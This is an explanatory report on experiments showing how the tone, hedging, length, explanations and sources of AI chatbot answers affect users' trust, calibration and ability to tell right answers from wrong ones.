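# How tone and presentation of accurate information shape user trust in AI answers

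## What tone, framing and trust mean, and how researchers measure them

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in fluent prose, and many people now use them where they once used a search engine. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a tracking poll in which 32% of US adults reported using such a tool for health information or advice in the past year. A chatbot can present the same fact in many ways, and experiments show that the presentation can change how much people believe it. Researchers still disagree about whether a given way of presenting answers helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them more trusting.

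Suppose someone asks how well the flu vaccine works. In a season when the vaccine matches the circulating viruses well, it lowers the risk of needing a doctor for flu by roughly 40 to 60%. A chatbot could put that in at least four ways:

- Certain: "In a well-matched season, the flu vaccine cuts your risk of a doctor's visit for flu by 40 to 60%."
- Hedged: "I'm not sure, but in a well-matched season the flu vaccine probably cuts your risk of a doctor's visit for flu by something like 40 to 60%."
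- Warm: "Great question, and good on you for looking after yourself! In a well-matched season, the flu vaccine cuts your risk of a doctor's visit for flu by 40 to 60%."
- Differently framed: "Even in a well-matched season, a vaccinated person keeps 40 to 60% of the risk of a doctor's visit for flu."

The last version expresses the same numbers the opposite way. *Presentation* means everything about an answer except the facts it states: its tone, framing, length and layout, and the sources it shows. *Tone* is the attitude an answer conveys, such as certain or hesitant, warm or detached. *Hedging* is wording that signals uncertainty, like "probably" above. *Framing* is the choice of emphasis, order, comparison and wording used to present true facts.

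Tone cannot always be separated from content. "Probably" sets a tone, but it is also a claim about the evidence, and hedging a well-established figure can mislead. Researchers face the same difficulty when they rewrite answers for an experiment. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility*, had GPT-4 write three answers (sights in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe, the plot of a film), then used a one-line instruction to have it rewrite each answer in the style of a person high or low in a personality trait. Each of the 190 participants saw answers for only one of five traits. Those who saw the conscientiousness set rated the credibility of the "conscientious" rewrites at 5.57 out of 7 and the unconscientious ones at 3.85. Some unknown part of this large gap comes from content, because the conscientious answers were longer (208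 words on average, against 141) and included extra information, such as exact measurements and a reminder to book tours early.

### Credibility, trust and reliance

*Credibility* is how believable a person judges a piece of information to be. *Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on the source of the information. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as accepting vulnerability to another party. *Reliance* is acting on an answer or adopting it. A person can find one answer credible without trusting the chatbot in general, and can rely on a chatbot they hardly trust because nothing better is available.

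Credibility, trust and reliance each need their own measure. To measure credibility, Byeon and colleagues asked for ratings of believability, accuracy, trustworthiness, bias and completeness. To measure trust, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) asked people how far they agreed with six statements, including "I can depend on the AI". To measure reliance, researchers need to observe a decision. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer reasoning questions, discuss some of them with an adviser and then answer again, and counted how often the adviser persuaded them. Logs of real conversations are a weaker guide. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they record what users say next but show little of their private beliefs or later decisions.

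Trust ratings are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, trust ratings correlated at r = 0.425 with people's tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. The correlation was negative within each of three experimental groups, though not significantly so in one of them.

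The two can also move in opposite directions. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants rated a conversational AI adviser as more likely to be mistaken than a hint that only named an answer, yet they followed the adviser far more often. Among those who learned the correct answer after each question and whose adviser or hint had been right so far, participants followed the adviser 67% of the time and the hint 25%. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students credited human teaching assistants with more authority than AI but turned to the AI more, partly because of social barriers to approaching a person.

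Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, measured both trust and decisions in one experiment. Their 407 participants decided whether to approve an expert-recommended budget for a fictional flood barrier, then talked with an assistant instructed to present counterarguments. The assistant's style affected how much confidence participants lost in the experts but had no detectable effect on their decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget later rejected it. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more.

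Much of this has ordinary explanations. People rate their trust in a system as a whole but make decisions about single cases. Their decisions also depend on how sure they are of their own view, how hard the task is and what else they could consult. A yes-or-no decision may not reveal a shift of a few points in confidence, which is one explanation Yazan and colleagues offer for their result. Behaviour is a better guide than stated trust to whether a tone does harm or good, although a choice about a fictional budget is only a stated choice with no real consequences.

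### Why manner affects belief

One well-studied explanation is that people treat ease of taking in information as a sign of truth. Psychologists call this felt ease or difficulty *processing fluency*. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, some in strong blue or red and others in paler or less legible colours. Students judged the easily legible statements true more often, but the effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

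Treating ease as a sign of quality is sometimes reasonable, because a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. But *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its cause. They also seem to learn the link between ease and truth from experience. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, a training phase that changed how fluency and truth were related was enough to reverse the effect.

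Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, apply this to chatbots. Polished prose used to take education and editing, which made it a rough sign of competence, but AI can now produce it with almost no effort. When they asked 81 people to rate short academic summaries from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual), polished fabrications averaged 6.28 and accurate summaries 5.78, with no reliable difference between them. The result is weaker than it looks because, in the condition without any label, the accurate text was always about quantum computing and the fabrications were about silk or matcha. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of topic.

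Ease can also help people spot misinformation. Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, gave 1,019 people an easy or a difficult task before asking them to identify misinformation. The easier tasks felt more fluent, people who felt that fluency also felt more capable of understanding current events, and those who felt more capable detected misinformation better. Because the ease came from an earlier task rather than the claims themselves, the study did not test how smooth writing in an answer affects people's judgements of that answer.

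A different explanation comes from the stereotype content model of the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues, in which people judge one another on *warmth* (friendly intent) and *competence* (ability). People appear to judge chatbots in a similar way. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of each. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a 7-point scale. The same step in warmth raised it by 0.6 points, with nearly all of the increase between minimal and medium. Only warmth made the chatbot seem more human. Competence here included capability and coherence, so the low-competence answers were presumably worse, and the 2.3-point increase is not an effect of tone alone.

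Zhou and colleagues summarise earlier work in which people assumed that machine output was more objective, accurate and authoritative than human output. Researchers call this kind of excessive trust algorithm appreciation. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is trusting a computer less than its record warrants. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people are less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, so aversion may be stronger where a task seems to call for human judgement. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI label made news headlines seem less accurate even when they were true.

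It is unclear how much these assumptions matter during a conversation. Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, but participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, and the AI's messages were about four times as long. About half the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to an AI, and this belief made no significant difference to how often they gave way (51% versus 47%). This suggests that the AI's advantage came mostly from what it wrote.

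### Why experiments include wrong answers

Although this report is about accurate information, many of the experiments use false answers. With right answers alone, a researcher cannot distinguish a tone that helps people recognise the truth from one that makes them agree with anything. In the fact-checking task of *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the AI's answers were always correct, while their confidence and detail varied. That design can show whether a tone raises belief in true answers, but not how the same tone would affect belief in false ones. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people a chatbot that was right on three questions and wrong on three. This let them detect that a warm style increased agreement specifically with the wrong answers.

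*Overreliance* means accepting wrong answers and *underreliance* means rejecting right ones. *Discrimination* is how well a person separates the two. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured this and found no settled method. The simplest approach counts wrong answers accepted and right ones rejected. It gives the AI credit, or blame, for answers that the person would have reached anyway. A stricter approach, which ten of the 22 used, records the person's answer before and after the advice and looks only at disagreements:

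- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, how often the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, how often the person held firm.

Trust ratings don't show whether a reader's trust is warranted. A reader who gives a chatbot 6 out of 7 may be following good advice, or may follow its advice whether or not it is good.

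Research on news used the same design earlier. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants. *Discernment*, the average accuracy rating of true items minus that of false items, was large, at 1.12 standard deviations. People were somewhat worse at accepting true news than at rejecting false news (a difference of 0.32), so there was more room to improve judgement by raising belief in true news. It is doubtful that this carries over to chatbots, because news readers in these studies leaned towards suspicion, whereas people in the experiments of Jones and colleagues tended to believe their AI adviser from the start.

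Studies of warnings also need to test both true and false claims. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, fact-checks and media-literacy tips lowered belief in both, so a test using only false claims would have made them look successful. Similarly, in a study of 500 chatbot users by Zhou and colleagues, structured warnings about AI risks lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations without making people more confident about when to rely on the AI. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cautions that a study's mix of true and false material can itself produce some of the scepticism the study records. An experiment in which half the AI's answers are wrong may likewise make people warier than they are in everyday use.

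### A worked example with invented numbers

In an example with invented figures, a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, first in a plain tone and then in a confident one.

| | Plain tone | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 12 (60%) | 17 (85%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 15 points | 5 points |
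| Share of accepted answers that are right | 83% | 81% |

The confident tone makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the gap between the acceptance rates for the two shrinks from 15 points to 5. Signal detection theory separates the ability to discriminate from a general tendency to answer "true", and its sensitivity index, d′, also falls, from 0.42 to 0.25. Yet users accept 12 more right answers and only 5 more wrong ones, because the chatbot is right far more often than it is wrong.

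Whether that is a good trade depends on the chatbot's accuracy and on the cost of each error. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *b* the benefit of accepting a right one and *c* the cost of accepting a wrong one, and count a rejected answer as zero. Per 100 answers, the confident tone then changes users' total benefit by

15*pb* − 25(1 − *p*)*c*.

At 80% accuracy this comes to 12*b* − 5*c*, so the confident tone is a net benefit as long as the harm from an error is less than 2.4 times the benefit of a right answer. That may well be true for a recipe but not for a drug dose. If the harm and benefit are equal, the tone does more harm than good once accuracy drops below 62.5%. At 50% accuracy, it adds 7.5 truths and 12.5 errors.

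Experiments can estimate how often users accept right and wrong answers, but they cannot by themselves show whether getting users to accept more right answers is worth having them accept more wrong ones, because researchers usually set the share of wrong answers for statistical convenience. A better model would still have this problem, since its remaining errors would be stated just as confidently. A tone that made users accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones would be better however accurate the model and however harmful its errors. The tone would have to be more confident when answers are right than when they are wrong, and measures of calibration test for this.

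### Where an answer's tone comes from

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers shape its manner. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on selected examples, which can teach it how to greet, hedge or decline. In *preference training*, they train it to give answers that human or automated raters prefer, and Zhang and colleagues point to evidence that this can reward plausibility and agreement over truth. A developer who builds a product on the model adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Instructions alone can change a model's manner a great deal, as Kadambi and colleagues showed when they varied warmth without retraining. Users can also influence the answers they get. ChatGPT and Claude let people enter their occupation, interests or values, and both draw on stored memories of earlier conversations.

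## Experiments on how certain an answer sounds

A language model calculates a probability for each word it might produce next, and researchers can use these probabilities to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Users don't normally see that estimate, so they have to judge from the wording, and a chatbot may explain its answer just as confidently when the estimate is 45% as when it is 95%.

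Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how well users' confidence and a model's own confidence track the accuracy of the model's answers. They call the difference the *calibration gap*, and they tested whether rewording the answers could narrow it. According to UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the main finding was that people generally overestimate how accurate the models' answers are.

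### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often answers are right. Of the answers to which a user gives an 80% chance, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of failure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the ratings into bins, take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

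ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

A score of zero is perfect. A separate measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), captures discrimination. AUC is the probability that the user rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a user rates ten answers:

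| User's confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 90 − 60 = 30 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60 − 40 = 20 points |

Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25. AUC uses all 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The user rated the right answer higher in 9 pairs, lower in 4, and the same in 12. Each tie counts as half, so AUC is (9 + 6) ÷ 25 = 0.60.

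Suppose the chatbot adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, and the user responds by lowering every rating by 25 points. ECE drops to 0.05, a large improvement, but AUC stays at 0.60. The user now has a realistic view of the chatbot's overall record but still doesn't know any better which answers to believe. So a fall in calibration error does not by itself show that a tone helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

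### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues used three now outdated models: GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to A, B, C and D, and scaled the four to add up to one. GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. To measure its confidence, they showed it its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability it assigned to "true".

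They then recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. In the second, 179 people saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty with three lengths. The researchers varied certainty by telling the model to mention that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version had no explanation, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

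People who read the default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. Certainty wording strongly affected people's confidence in the answers. For all three models, confidence was higher with "somewhat sure" than with "not sure", and highest with "sure".

The researchers next simulated a chatbot whose wording matches its internal confidence. They used no new participants and kept only the existing ratings where the wording fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of the "not sure" version when the model's probability was 65% or less, the "somewhat sure" version when it was above 65% and up to 75%, and the "sure" version when it was higher.

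| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Users, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Users, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Users, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
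| Users, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The gain in AUC matters most, since a general drop in confidence could not have produced it. Users did better because the wording now conveyed some of the model's own information about which answers were uncertain.

The gain would probably be smaller in practice. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure the improvement. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the GPT-3.5 figures were 0.203 for calibration error and 0.649 for AUC, a smaller improvement over the default explanations. Asking a model to explain why it is unsure also changes what it says. For a physics question about colliding carts, one "not sure" explanation ended by naming a different, wrong option. A further experiment with 81 people partly addressed this by having the models rewrite their default explanations in more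 or less confident language. AUC was 0.678 and 0.689, so most of the benefit seems to come from the wording.

The evidence that users are overconfident is weaker than the evidence that they discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers. The researchers picked questions evenly across levels of model confidence, so they included many more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of the ones participants saw. Someone who expected its ordinary accuracy would have looked overconfident in this experiment. With GPT-4o, users' calibration was also not much worse than the model's own (0.165 against 0.141), but their discrimination was as poor as with the other two models.

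Matched wording helped participants judge the AI better, but it also didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants answered after seeing the model's answer, and they usually had no better one to give. They went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. An honest "I'm not sure" is useful to someone who can look the answer up, ask an expert or hold off acting on it.

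### Longer explanations

Length also raised confidence, which was highest after a long explanation, lower after a short one, and lowest after the bare statement. Long explanations gave readers more to check but did not appear to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the researchers found moderate evidence of no difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read shallowly and treated length itself as a sign of accuracy. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and experts might get more out of the extra detail. However, participants who thought they knew a topic well were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

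Both of these AUC figures are slightly lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 for default explanations. This is expected, because before the matching step the certainty wording was unrelated to whether an answer was right, so relying on it added noise to readers' judgments. The comparison is only suggestive because it is between different groups of people, but it fits the idea that arbitrary confidence makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

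### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedging in a setting closer to ordinary searching, where participants could open links in an AI's answers or search the web themselves. In September 2023, 404 online workers in the United States each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions whose answers few laypeople would know. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine, whose answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing that July. The researchers chose the questions so that four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong.

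One group saw the answers without hedges. Two other groups saw a hedge at the start of half the answers, picked at random. The hedge was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The fourth group had no AI.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
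| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct where the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct where the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same directions, but they were not significant. First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

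People without AI did about as well as those who saw first-person hedges, and ten points better than those who saw unhedged answers. This is little evidence about whether AI search is useful in general, because the researchers had arranged for the AI to be wrong half the time. But it does show that wrong answers can lead people away from correct ones they would otherwise have found. On the questions the AI got wrong, access to its unhedged answers cut accuracy from 65% to 33%.

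The first-person hedges were random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. People who saw them still accepted fewer wrong answers (52% instead of 67%) and no fewer right ones, probably because the hedges prompted them to check the answers elsewhere. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had only the explanation and their own knowledge to go on, so a hedge could help them only if it indicated how likely the answer was to be right.

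Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, but on individual answers, impersonal hedges reduced agreement more. Agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9% when an impersonal hedge appeared, and from 79.5% to 73.4% when a first-person hedge appeared, a drop that was not significant. The first-person group seems to have become warier of the AI in general. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, they answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. The researchers did not test this difference directly and the estimates are imprecise, but it suggests that "I'm not sure" changes people's view of the system, while "it's not clear" changes their view of the question. In their own explanations, participants who saw first-person hedges were also more likely to attribute the uncertainty to the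 AI's limitations (21% against 7%).

### Does a hedge have to track error?

Hedging can help even when it doesn't fall only on wrong answers. Random hedges helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but this benefit depended on the AI being wrong half the time.

Comparing hedged with unhedged answers within the same group shows the cost. Where the AI was right, an impersonal hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. Where it was wrong, the hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. With *p* again as the share of answers that are right, a random impersonal hedge therefore changes users' accuracy by

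−11.7*p* + 15.2(1 − *p*) percentage points.

This is positive only while *p* is below about 57%. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the hedge would leave users with about nine fewer correct answers in every hundred. The same calculation for first-person hedges gives a break-even point of roughly 70%. These figures are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, leave out any effect on the answers without hedges, and assume that people would react the same way to a more accurate AI. Still, it is clear enough that indiscriminate hedging can protect users of a poor system but leads users to reject more correct answers as the system improves.

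Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, found a similar drawback from a much smaller change. They showed 68 people an AI's answers to factual questions along with its reasoning, sometimes adding a sentence at the end saying that the AI was confident or unsure about its reasoning. People accepted the answer 96% of the time with the confident sentence, 91% with neither and 84% with the unsure one. The researchers varied whether the reasoning was sound, but the answer is right in every version of the example they print. If the answers were right throughout the study, the unsure sentence only made people reject more right answers.

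Random hedges may also lose their effect with use. More than half of the people who saw hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment (102 of 186) thought the AI hedged because it had been unable to settle that particular question. That is a sensible interpretation, and random hedging exploits it. The experiment lasted only about 20 minutes, whereas over months of use people could notice that the hedges meant nothing.

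### Confident wording and attention to errors

Sounding sure may also make people read less critically. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 online workers one moral scenario each, a picture with a short text, along with an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or deliberately flawed, with a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers also varied the wording, using hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral phrasing, or confident phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that".

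Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Their agreement with the AI's verdict and their trust in it hardly changed (trust was 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 out of 7).

The evidence is less clear on whether hedged wording made people better at finding errors or just more willing to report them. People flagged the three kinds of flawed reasoning 58% of the time on average, and sound reasoning 15.5% of the time. The rates for the three tones average 46%, so they appear to include the sound reasoning, where any report of an error is a false alarm. Some of the drop in reports under confident wording could therefore be a drop in false alarms. But the effect was largest for missing steps, the hardest errors to spot, which suggests that people did overlook some real flaws. The study deliberately used moral questions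 as a hard test, because readers have no agreed answer to check the reasoning against. The effect may be smaller for questions of fact.

Witten (2025), in *AAU Research*, describes an experiment by three master's students at Aalborg University in Denmark. They had 24 people use a chatbot to answer 20 yes-or-no questions on music, health, geography and physics. The chatbot sounded either certain or uncertain, and called itself either "I" or "the system". When it sounded certain, people rated it as more competent and more often chose it as their main source. But some distrusted certainty, especially when the chatbot gave nothing to back it up. "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately," one participant said. Others thought the chatbot seemed more honest when it admitted doubt. Many used Google's top result as a check, and often trusted it more than the chatbot even when the two agreed.

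The averages are imprecise because there were only 24 participants, and the reported results don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The interviews are more useful because they show that the same phrase can sound competent to one person and evasive or arrogant to another. In another study, cited in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust, which is further evidence that more certainty doesn't always mean more trust. If mild doubt makes a chatbot seem candid, a hedge on a wrong answer could make that answer more believable. Kim and colleagues also worry that someone could deliberately add hedges to make a model more persuasive.

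### How readers interpret hedges

Wording can convey a model's confidence only if readers take phrases roughly as intended, and they broadly do. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it. The rate was 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is hard to justify from their meaning, and a developer who chose between them for style could change how often people rely on the answer.

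Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to mark the range of confidence that each of 80 phrased answers per language seemed to express. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest phrases than speakers of most of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest. Only seven to ten annotators per language remained after quality checks, so these differences may partly reflect individuals. Even so, a chatbot that translated its English hedges word for word could easily sound more or less sure than it did in English. Because the ranges are so wide, readers can tell "probably" from "certainly", but they can't tell from such phrases whether an answer has a 70% or an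 80% chance of being right.

### Training models to word their confidence accurately

The other requirement is that the model's wording reflect its chances of being right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* summarises earlier work in which English-language models were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. Terranova and colleagues compared four ways of measuring a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The model's internal probabilities were best calibrated, followed by how often it gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, then the hedges in its prose, and last the confidence it stated as a number. Models therefore lose some information about their confidence when they put it into words.

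Fine-tuning to follow instructions made the internal probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones but less well calibrated. It also consistently improved the calibration of confidence stated in words or numbers. So evidence that later training damages a model's internal calibration doesn't show that its wording has become less honest.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models on the problem directly and then tested the result on people. Their method needs trivia questions with known answers, and it works as follows:

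- A "speaker" model writes ten different responses to each question.
- A "listener" model decides whether to accept each response. The researchers delete the answer itself from the text, so that the listener has to go mainly by how convincing the rest sounds.
- They rank the responses. Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects come joint first. A right answer that it rejects ranks lower, and a wrong answer that it accepts ranks lowest.
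- They use preference training to move the speaker towards the higher-ranked responses.

Unlike random hedging, this training rewards doubt only when the answer is wrong and penalises it when the answer is right. With the simulated listener, AUC rose by an average of 0.207 across three speaker models. When people then accepted or rejected answers to 100 trivia questions, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from a trained model, with no significant fall in their acceptance of right ones.

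Some of the gain came from the trained models saying "I don't know" more often when they were likely to be wrong, rather than from their tone. The models (Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 3) are old and mostly small, and trivia questions have short answers that a program can mark. It's harder to see how to build such a ranking for advice or analysis, where a long answer may be partly right. The test also didn't show whether people would keep using a chatbot that expressed doubt more often. However, Kim and colleagues cite a study of a music recommender in which accurate signals of confidence increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance.

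Besides hedging more, the trained models tended to sound more authoritative and include more detail when they were right. Steyvers and colleagues had found that extra length made people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it was correct. In *LACIE*, detail became one sign of a correct answer, because the training rewarded a convincing manner only when the answer was correct.

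## Experiments on explanations, sources and layout

Most chatbots give reasons for their answers, and many add links or show some of the model's reasoning. A reader who can't tell whether "I'm fairly sure" is justified may still spot a gap in an argument, or open a link and find that the page contradicts the answer. But explanations and links can also impress people who never examine them.

### Explanations and sources compared

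Some of the researchers who ran the hedging experiment on medical questions later tested explanations and sources together. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and maths questions. In 11 cases, a participant reached the right answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these the participant had checked a source.

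In the main experiment, 308 US adults answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Theta's answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links, or with both. The links led to real, relevant pages. Participants could open them but were not supposed to search the web themselves.

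| Agreed with the AI when it was | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. These changes matter more than the agreement rates themselves, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, which led participants to agree with wrong answers more often than right ones when neither came with an explanation or sources.

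When an answer already had sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, reversing most of the reduction the sources had produced. It also raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 percentage points. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, the explanation would still give them about five more correct answers in every hundred.

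When Theta explained its answer without giving sources, participants rated how well it had justified the answer almost the same whether it was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% wanted to ask one after seeing an answer alone, compared with 28% after seeing an answer with an explanation.

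Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time and with the other explained wrong answers 83% of the time. The contradictions appeared on only three questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference.

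### Explanations of problems people can't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested more kinds of explanation on harder problems. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Most participants knew enough to follow a solution but not to produce one. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

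- One group saw only the answer.
- One saw the full *reasoning trace*, the text that the model generates before it answers.
- One saw a summary of the trace, similar to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users.
- One saw an argument for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards.
- One saw arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
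|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, every explanation format widened the gap between right and wrong answers, and the full trace widened it as much as arguments for and against did. These figures don't support the sharp contrast the paper draws when it concludes that only arguments for and against really improved discrimination and that the other formats merely persuaded. "False trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest with no explanation (47.3%) and lowest with arguments for and against (40.9%).

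People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, so this format may suit tasks where mistakes do serious harm. Compared with people who saw the trace, they accepted about 7 percentage points fewer of the right answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, that is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. All of these comparisons are tentative, because each rate is based on about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of around ten points.

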